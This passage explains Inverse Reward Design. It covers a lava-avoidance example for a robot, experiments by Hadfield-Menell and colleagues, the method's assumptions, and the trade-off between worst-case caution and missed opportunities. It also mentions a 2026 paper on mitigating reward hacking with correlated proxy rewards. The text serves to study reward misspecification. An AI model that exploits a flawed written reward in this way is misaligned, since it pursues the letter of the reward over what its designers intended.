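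On average the lava is worth 0, so the direct route returns −5 and beats the detour's −9. Uncertainty about the lava's value is therefore not enough to make the robot avoid it. The robot also has to plan cautiously, by choosing the route with the best worst case. The direct route's worst case is −25, so the robot then takes the detour.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested the method on simulated maps where lava covered 5 per cent of the ground. Robots that used it entered the lava much less often than robots that followed the written reward literally, even when the robots had no label for lava and saw only unfamiliar sensor readings. The method worked less well when the written reward depended on a program that first classified each square as dirt, grass or target. It then had to find a weighted sum of the raw sensor readings that matched behaviour planned from those labels, and estimate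 how uncertain that sum was.

The method assumes that the agent knows the environment the designer had in mind, that the agent's list of possible intentions includes something close to the real one, and that the designer's mistakes follow a simple random pattern. The experiments used rewards that were weighted sums of features. The method also had to solve a planning problem repeatedly, which would be slow for a humanoid.

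The rewards that experts wrote for Hungry-Thirsty are mixed evidence for these assumptions. Many were right for the easy layout and wrong for the hard one, which is the kind of reward the method is meant to interpret. But 17 per cent failed even in the easy layout, and most participants made the same mistake of grading states one by one, which an agent designed for random errors would misinterpret.

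Caution can also make an agent miss good outcomes. *Inverse Reward Design* gives the example of a pot of gold, which a robot that avoids anything unfamiliar would also avoid. Stopping is usually reasonable for a walking robot that meets ice for the first time. But a trading agent meets unfamiliar conditions all the time, so planning for the worst case would often keep it in cash.

*Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) instead builds caution into training, by training a policy against a set of rewards that correlate well enough with the true one. The designer has to decide how wide the set should be. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expect that the agent will make better use of its uncertainty by asking the designer follow-up questions, such as whether it may cross the ice.
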